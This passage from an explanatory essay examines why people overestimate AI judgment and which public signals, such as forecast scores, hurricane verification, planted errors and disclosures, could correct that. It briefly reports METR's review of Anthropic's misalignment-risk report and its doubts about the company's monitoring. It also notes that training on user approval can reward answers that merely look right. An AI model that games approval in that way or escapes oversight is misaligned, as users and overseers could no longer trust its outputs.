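The old ambition came back in February 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which had seemed to require broad knowledge and a feel for language. IBM decided to apply the technology to medicine, and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, later called health care the company's "moonshot". The product that got the most attention was Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. In its publicity, IBM emphasized that Watson could read far more medical research than any doctor.

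Watson's treatment advice came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, rather than from that reading. The doctors trained the system by telling it which treatments they would choose for particular patients, many of them invented. Internal IBM documents that the health news site STAT obtained in 2018 listed 635 training cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. Watson was a newer kind of program than MYCIN, but its recommendations depended just as heavily on what a few experts had said they would do.

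Hospitals in several countries bought or tried Watson, and most of the published evidence concerned how often it agreed with their doctors. At Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India, Watson's options for 638 breast cancer patients included the treatment the hospital's panel of specialists chose in 93% of cases, after the panel had reconsidered the cases where it and Watson had differed. At a hospital in Copenhagen, agreement was only about 33%, and the doctors dropped the project.

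Neither figure shows how good the advice was. A system that always agreed with the doctors couldn't improve their decisions, and when it disagreed, the agreement rate couldn't show who was right. The low figure in Denmark may mean only that Danish and New York doctors treat cancer differently. Doctors outside the United States had complained to STAT that the advice reflected American practice. To find out whether Watson helped, researchers would have had to compare outcomes for patients whose doctors used it with outcomes for similar patients whose doctors didn't.

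The internal documents also described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, a fictional man with lung cancer had severe bleeding, and Watson suggested a drug that carried a warning against use in such patients. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the product was useless for most cases and that the hospital had bought it "for marketing".

A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost more than $62 million and ended before the hospital used the system to treat patients. The auditors who reported the figure in 2017 examined contracts and payments and said they took no view on the science, though newspapers often cite the project as proof that Watson didn't work. IBM eventually withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners.

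### Is it happening again?

Much of this resembles what companies and reporters do with AI now. IBM took Watson from winning a quiz show to advising on cancer treatment, much as people now assume that an AI that can prove a theorem can also give good advice about a divorce. The experts who evaluated MYCIN mostly graded answers to written cases, as do those who evaluate medical AI today. Vendors still publish their own estimates of savings, and buyers still treat one another's purchases as evidence that the systems work.

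Current language models are very different from expert systems. MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection, and adding a new subject took months of work with experts. A current language model can respond to questions about infections, tax and computer parts in the same conversation, and would almost certainly flag an amniotic fluid sample from a man as an error. It learned from enormous amounts of text and examples, so nobody had to write each expert's knowledge as rules. This removes much of the bottleneck that limited expert systems. It also partly answers the Dreyfuses' objection, because a system that learns from examples can pick up patterns that no expert has stated.

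These advantages make it harder for users to know when to stop trusting a language model than it was with MYCIN in 1979. MYCIN's limits were easy to find because anyone could read its list of organisms, and a doctor who doubted its advice could ask for the rule behind it. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, with no list of the ones it handles badly. It can also explain its answers, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe how it reached them.

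The strongest reason to treat present systems differently is that they have solved problems that no expert could. MYCIN could be more thorough than the doctors who supplied its rules, but it could use only the knowledge that came from them and the medical literature. Watson for Oncology could at best reproduce the choices of one hospital. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 can't have come from copying what experts already knew, and a hurricane model that beats the official forecast is doing more than reproducing the forecasters' judgments. No expert system of the 1980s had comparable results across such different fields.

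The failed predictions about expert systems in 1984 are a weak reason to dismiss similar claims about AI today. Those systems failed mostly because people had to write and maintain the rules by hand, type in the facts and buy special computers, and these problems have largely gone. Their commercial failure did not refute the good test results. MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists in ten test cases, and XCON successfully configured computers. People were wrong to believe that similar programs would soon match experts in general.

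The history justifies ignoring headlines and spending as evidence that an expert system works. In 1985 magazines praised both systems that worked and systems that companies would soon abandon, and customers paid for both. A manager couldn't have told them apart from the coverage or the sales, but could have learned something about how well DEC's system worked by asking the company how many of the previous month's orders had come back wrong.

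## Which signals would correct public overestimation?

If DEC had published how many orders its system configured wrongly, the figure would have been a calibration signal, public information that moves belief about a system toward its real performance. Such a signal has to reach the people who hold the belief, and those who profit from the belief should not be able to influence the signal easily. It also has to concern the relevant task, since a count of wrongly configured computers is no evidence about medicine. It must be able to raise or lower trust, because a signal that can only lower trust will eventually make people underrate a good system.

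A signal can have all these qualities and still change nothing, as many printed warnings do. The best evidence for a proposal is therefore a case or experiment in which people changed their beliefs, or how much they relied on a system, after receiving the signal.

### Forecasts that anyone can score

Public forecasts meet most of these conditions. A forecaster gives a probability before the event, and afterwards anyone can see what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score:

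Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the forecaster's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time, but one always claims to be 95% sure and the other 70% sure.

| Stated confidence | Penalty when right (70% of answers) | Penalty when wrong (30%) | Brier score |
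|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The advisers know equally much, but the overconfident one scores worse than a person who knows nothing and always says 50%. For an adviser whose confidence never varies, the score works out as

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

The second part is a penalty for bad calibration, which overconfidence can only increase. Advisers also score better when they know which of their answers to doubt. A third adviser might state 90% confidence on half the questions and get 90% of those right, then state 50% confidence on the rest and get half of those right. That adviser is also right 70% of the time but scores 0.17.

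Forecasters can still inflate their scores by choosing easy questions, so they all have to answer the same ones, and do so before the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that AI beat top human forecasters tested models on questions whose outcomes were already known, so the answers may have been in the training data.

### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's path and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead, and publishes its errors after the season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, did this for 2025, the first season in which the center used AI models in its daily work. They compared the official forecast and the leading models on the same storms and times, and measured each against a simple baseline that uses only the habits of past storms and the current storm's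 motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

A forecast that misses by 60 miles when the baseline misses by 200 has a skill of 70%. Without the baseline, a hard season would look like bad forecasting. In 2025, the center's longer-range forecasts of Atlantic storm strength had errors 40% to 50% above the recent average. But the baseline's errors rose by up to 90%, so the storms were probably harder to predict.

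Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecast of Atlantic storms' paths up to three days ahead, and in the eastern Pacific it did better from two to five days ahead. The official forecast was better at predicting the strength of Atlantic storms at two of the lead times and about level at the rest. The comparison excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model wasn't available in time for them.

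The center had a reason to make its own staff look good, but it still reported that a machine had beaten them. It also reported missing its targets for two-day Atlantic forecasts. The average error was 53.4 nautical miles for a storm's path, against a goal of 52, and 13.7 knots for its strength, against a goal of 10. Hiding much of this would have been hard because so many people can see where a hurricane goes.

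DeepMind's hurricane model increased its lead in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to September 6, the model's five-day path forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, but its strength forecasts were only equally accurate. Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Two well-known physics-based systems put landfall a day or more too late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

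Here a public record justified more trust in AI, and professionals came to rely on it more. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts its staff use, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind claims in its announcement, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), that the model can give an extra day of warning. Readers can compare that claim with two seasons of errors that other people measured. The company is also releasing the model, so outsiders can test it.

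An AI system's success at one task may not justify trusting it with a related one. In 2025 a European AI model predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's did, but its predictions of their strength were worse than a guess from historical averages, Lowry reports. Someone who concluded from the path predictions that AI can forecast hurricanes could have badly underestimated a dangerous storm. In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that, when tested on the 2025 storms, cut the error in strength to a third of its previous size.

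The weak point is how the record reaches the public. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, published after the 2025 season, Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's own figures for storm paths appear to contradict this. The official forecast is still worth following because it is steadier. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to avoid this, because a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. This steadiness makes the official forecast more useful, and Hogsett could have said so without claiming that it was also the most accurate.

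### Wars, elections and prices

Forecasting world events is closer to what most people mean by judgment. The strongest human forecasters are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they still led ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasts, in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, give or take a year or so.

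In July 2026, the institute that runs ForecastBench published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which describes the results as more consistent with a tie than with a lead for AI. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. It also pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

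A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
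| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap as large as last summer's more than nine times in ten. A sample this noisy could also miss a modest difference, so the result doesn't prove the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The evidence supports the claim that the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people on questions like these, but not the same claim about an ordinary bot.

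It is also unclear how far the claim extends to other questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further than Wilson's figures, stating that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but it treats as unknown how this success carries over to others. One example is a conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, which nobody can score if the Democrats lose.

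Public scores have changed some minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, citing the ForecastBench result, the bots that held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, and AI's success with open math problems. But de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and most people, unlike the unusually well-informed few who follow forecasting leaderboards, will never see these scores. Even the hurricane models only "hit the mainstream", as Lowry put it, in October 2026, when the *New York Times* and CNN ran stories about them the week Isaias struck Florida.

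### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

A company could reach far more people by printing an accuracy figure beside every answer. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the effect of such a figure in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their first experiment, 1,994 Americans predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of daters in an earlier test, while others had read nothing about its accuracy. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

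People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the others did. After 20 predictions, all the participants learned that the model had got 80% of those cases right, and how well they had done themselves. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before this feedback, but only 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents per right answer made no detectable difference.

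Two more experiments varied how well the model did on the first 20 cases. When it got only 55% right, people who had read that it was 60% accurate and people who had read 90% followed it about equally often afterwards. But when the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they still affected how often people followed the model after a poor performance. So experience weakens the effect of a stated figure without always removing it. People seemed to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

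The stated figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on earlier daters, then picked cases on which all four agreed. A vendor can do something similar by quoting a true score from a favorable test. A record of the buyer's own cases is harder for the vendor to skew, and it always covers the task the buyer needs done.

But such a record has to be long enough to show how accurate the model really is. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and found that they relied heavily on the model's results over just 20 cases. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or lower, or 90% or higher, on about four in ten sets of that size. Participants also saw the model's confidence in each prediction. High confidence made them think a prediction was more likely to be right but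 didn't reliably make them follow it, which is a reason to expect less from matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence.

A stated accuracy figure can also raise trust when it should lower it. In an experiment on detecting deceptive writing, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that people trusted a model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. The task had two possible answers, so random guessing would also be right about 50% of the time. Explaining the figure as a frequency, such as "right in 50 cases out of 100", removed almost all of this effect. A later experiment on the same kind of task, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant rise in trust from an accuracy statement combined with guidelines, so the problem may depend on how designers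 present the number. An accuracy label would be safer if it also gave the accuracy of guessing and of the people who now do the work.

### Planted errors

When a system is rarely wrong, users could wait months to see enough errors to learn from. An organization can shorten the wait by planting wrong answers and telling users afterwards which ones they missed. Airports train security staff in a similar way, by sometimes adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

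Planting errors also makes it possible to estimate how many real errors nobody noticed. Suppose a hospital plants 20 wrong suggestions in a year's scans and its radiologists catch 12 of them, or 60%. If they also caught 9 real errors by the AI, there were probably about 15 real errors (9 ÷ 0.6), including 6 that nobody noticed. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. It will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

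Planted errors give a signal about the right task, and the vendor can't shape it if the hospital chooses the errors. The signal can also raise trust, since a hospital that catches most of the planted errors but hardly any real ones has learned that its AI is good. In the feedback experiments, students followed a bad assistant much less after learning that it had been wrong, which suggests that planted errors could change behavior. But the hospital must correct every planted error before it affects a patient, and must keep reminding doctors that it planted most of the mistakes they saw. Otherwise doctors may trust the AI too little. Rechkemmer and Yin cite work in which people's trust fell after a system's errors and didn't fully recover after an equal number of right decisions. Planted errors also reach only the people who use the system at work, not a voter or a minister who has heard that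 it beats doctors.

### Prompts that make people think first

Software can also prompt users to stop and think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people doing writing tasks, such as analyzing a long set of product reviews. An AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group went straight to the draft.

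The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Using both prompts together seemed no better, and perhaps worse. Users rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, however, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would pick the less effective one. Training on users' approval can similarly reward answers that only look right.

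Ghosh and colleagues review earlier work that found a similar conflict, in which people tended to dislike the prompts that protected them best. Users also learn nothing from a prompt about how accurate the system is, so it may save someone from one bad draft without changing their opinion of AI. Prompts are a promising way to change behavior, but they are hardly a calibration signal.

### Lists of failures

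Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, which can help people who would otherwise think they were alone. If the Post Office had had to publish every complaint about Horizon, a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall or a defense lawyer looking for evidence of a fault could have found hundreds of similar cases.

A register of failures is a poor measure of how good a system is because it leaves out the successes. Suppose one chatbot has 40 reported failures in 10 million medical conversations and another has 10 in 100,000. The first has four times as many entries, but the second fails 25 times as often. People would also report more failures of a famous system than of an obscure one, and companies whose staff check carefully for failures would look worse than companies that never check. Without the number of uses, a register can only lower people's opinion of a system,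 and it may do so most for a more reliable one.

Registering tests before anyone runs them would be better. A company would announce which version it would test, on which cases and against whom, and would then have to report the result whatever it was. Medical researchers already do this with many drug trials. Registration would have exposed the contract-reading company that tested ten versions on five sets of documents and advertised the best. The Metaculus tournament works similarly, because the bots have to submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

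### Would teaching people about AI help?

Schools and employers often propose AI literacy as the remedy, but a study from Aalto University in Finland, published in a journal's February 2026 issue, seems to weaken the case for it. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got about 13 right, roughly three more than earlier test takers without AI, but thought they had got about 17. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own results less accurately.

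In the second experiment, 452 people could earn a bonus by estimating their own scores correctly. People with ChatGPT still overestimated their scores, by similar amounts whether they had done well or badly. In the group without AI, the weakest participants misjudged their scores the most.

This measures people's beliefs about themselves. A person who expects 17 right answers may be overrating ChatGPT, their own skill in using it, or both, and the score can't separate these. ChatGPT working alone did better than the people who used it, so anyone who concluded that it was better than they were at these questions would have been correct.

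The study also measured literacy without teaching it, so it can't show that a course would make people worse judges of themselves. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* presented the result as a finding about how much people use AI, but the questionnaire was about what they know. Overestimation is also not universal. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, and all five groups guessed too low on average, by half a question to one question. Giving people feedback on their own thinking did not significantly change how accurate they were.

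The most relevant evidence on teaching is still the trial with physicians in Pakistan, where ChatGPT's errors lowered their scores despite 20 hours of training. Perhaps courses teach the wrong thing, since knowing how a language model chooses its next word is little help in deciding whether to believe its advice about a pension. A student would probably learn more by asking a chatbot 50 questions from a subject they know well, writing down how sure they felt about each answer and then checking. They would then have their own record of when the chatbot was right and how sure they had been, though only for that subject.

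### What companies disclose, and who checks it

OpenAI made a useful disclosure in November 2026 when it published separate success rates for different kinds of work by its research agents. A reader who knew only the overall rate of 46% would underestimate the agents by 33 points at checking training runs and overestimate them by 21 points at writing code to run finished models. Such figures concern particular tasks and can either raise or lower people's estimates of what an AI system can do.

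The company can easily shape these figures, however, even unintentionally. OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, on tasks its staff had chosen to hand over. The overall rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. The agents may have improved that much, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. If researchers had instead handed over harder work, the rate would understate the improvement. An outsider would need results on a fixed set of tasks to separate changes in the agents from changes in the work they were given.

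Outside review can supply some of what disclosure lacks. In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

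That review was about danger, but the same kind of review could be useful for claims that AI judges better than people. METR accepted a company's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, which a company would never do in a press release and a hostile columnist seldom does. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made it think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reviewer of a medical AI could likewise ask to see unreleased versions and unreported cases.

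But the reviewer depends on the company for access, and few patients or loan applicants will read the result. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will invest too little in good tests because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a sound comparison of AI and doctors costs $3 million and saves the public $10 million in bad decisions, but the company that builds it can earn only $2 million from it. The company would lose $1 million, so it won't build the test, even though society as a whole would be $7 million better off. This is a strong argument for public funding and independent management, especially since the company with the most to gain from a test is usually the one selling the AI.

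### When no answer arrives in time

Overestimation is easiest to correct when someone eventually learns whether the system's decisions were right. For other decisions, an organization can sometimes arrange to find out. In the earlier example, a bank's AI system rejected 400 applicants, 300 of whom would have repaid. If the bank lent to 20 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, about 15 would repay, and the bank would discover that its system was turning away good customers. If a default costs three times what a good loan earns, the experiment would break even. If it costs five times as much, the bank would lose the profit on ten good loans, a small loss for what it would learn.

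Nobody can do the same with patients who would be harmed by the wrong treatment. A hospital could ask several specialists to judge advice from the AI and from other doctors without knowing which is which, as the MYCIN team did. The specialists should judge separately so they don't influence each other. Their judgments would still only measure what experts think of the advice, not whether it works. The proposed trials with real patients and a proper human baseline would be better evidence, but they will take years.

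Some larger questions contain smaller ones whose answers can be checked. A chatbot that favors a tax cut may predict its effect on next year's government revenue, and people can score that prediction. A good score would justify more trust in the chatbot's revenue forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the tax cut was fair, because people who agree about every number can still disagree about fairness. There is no such score for advice on whether to leave a marriage, and the accurate public statement is that nobody has shown whether AI gives better advice on this than a sensible friend. That should lower confidence equally among people who are sure it does and people who are sure it doesn't.

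### The cost of general distrust

It is tempting to skip all this and simply warn people not to trust AI. How much that would cost follows from the formula for the accuracy of a person and an AI choosing between two options. Suppose a campaign makes people *d* percentage points less likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then

change in accuracy = *d* × (1 − 2*a*)

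With an AI that is 90% accurate, people who followed advice as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did would be right about 85% of the time. A campaign that made them 20 percentage points less likely to follow both right and wrong advice would cut their accuracy to 69%. If the AI were right half the time, the campaign would make no difference. General distrust helps only if the AI is wrong more often than it is right, and few people would keep using such a system.

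If the campaign could instead make doctors follow wrong advice 20 percentage points less often, without changing how often they follow right advice, accuracy would rise from 85% to 87%. The gain is small because a system that is 90% accurate makes few errors, but it might save lives in an emergency department if the errors caught were the dangerous ones. A sign above the screen saying that AI can make mistakes wouldn't achieve this, because doctors would need to know where the system tends to fail, for example that it misses heart attacks in young women.
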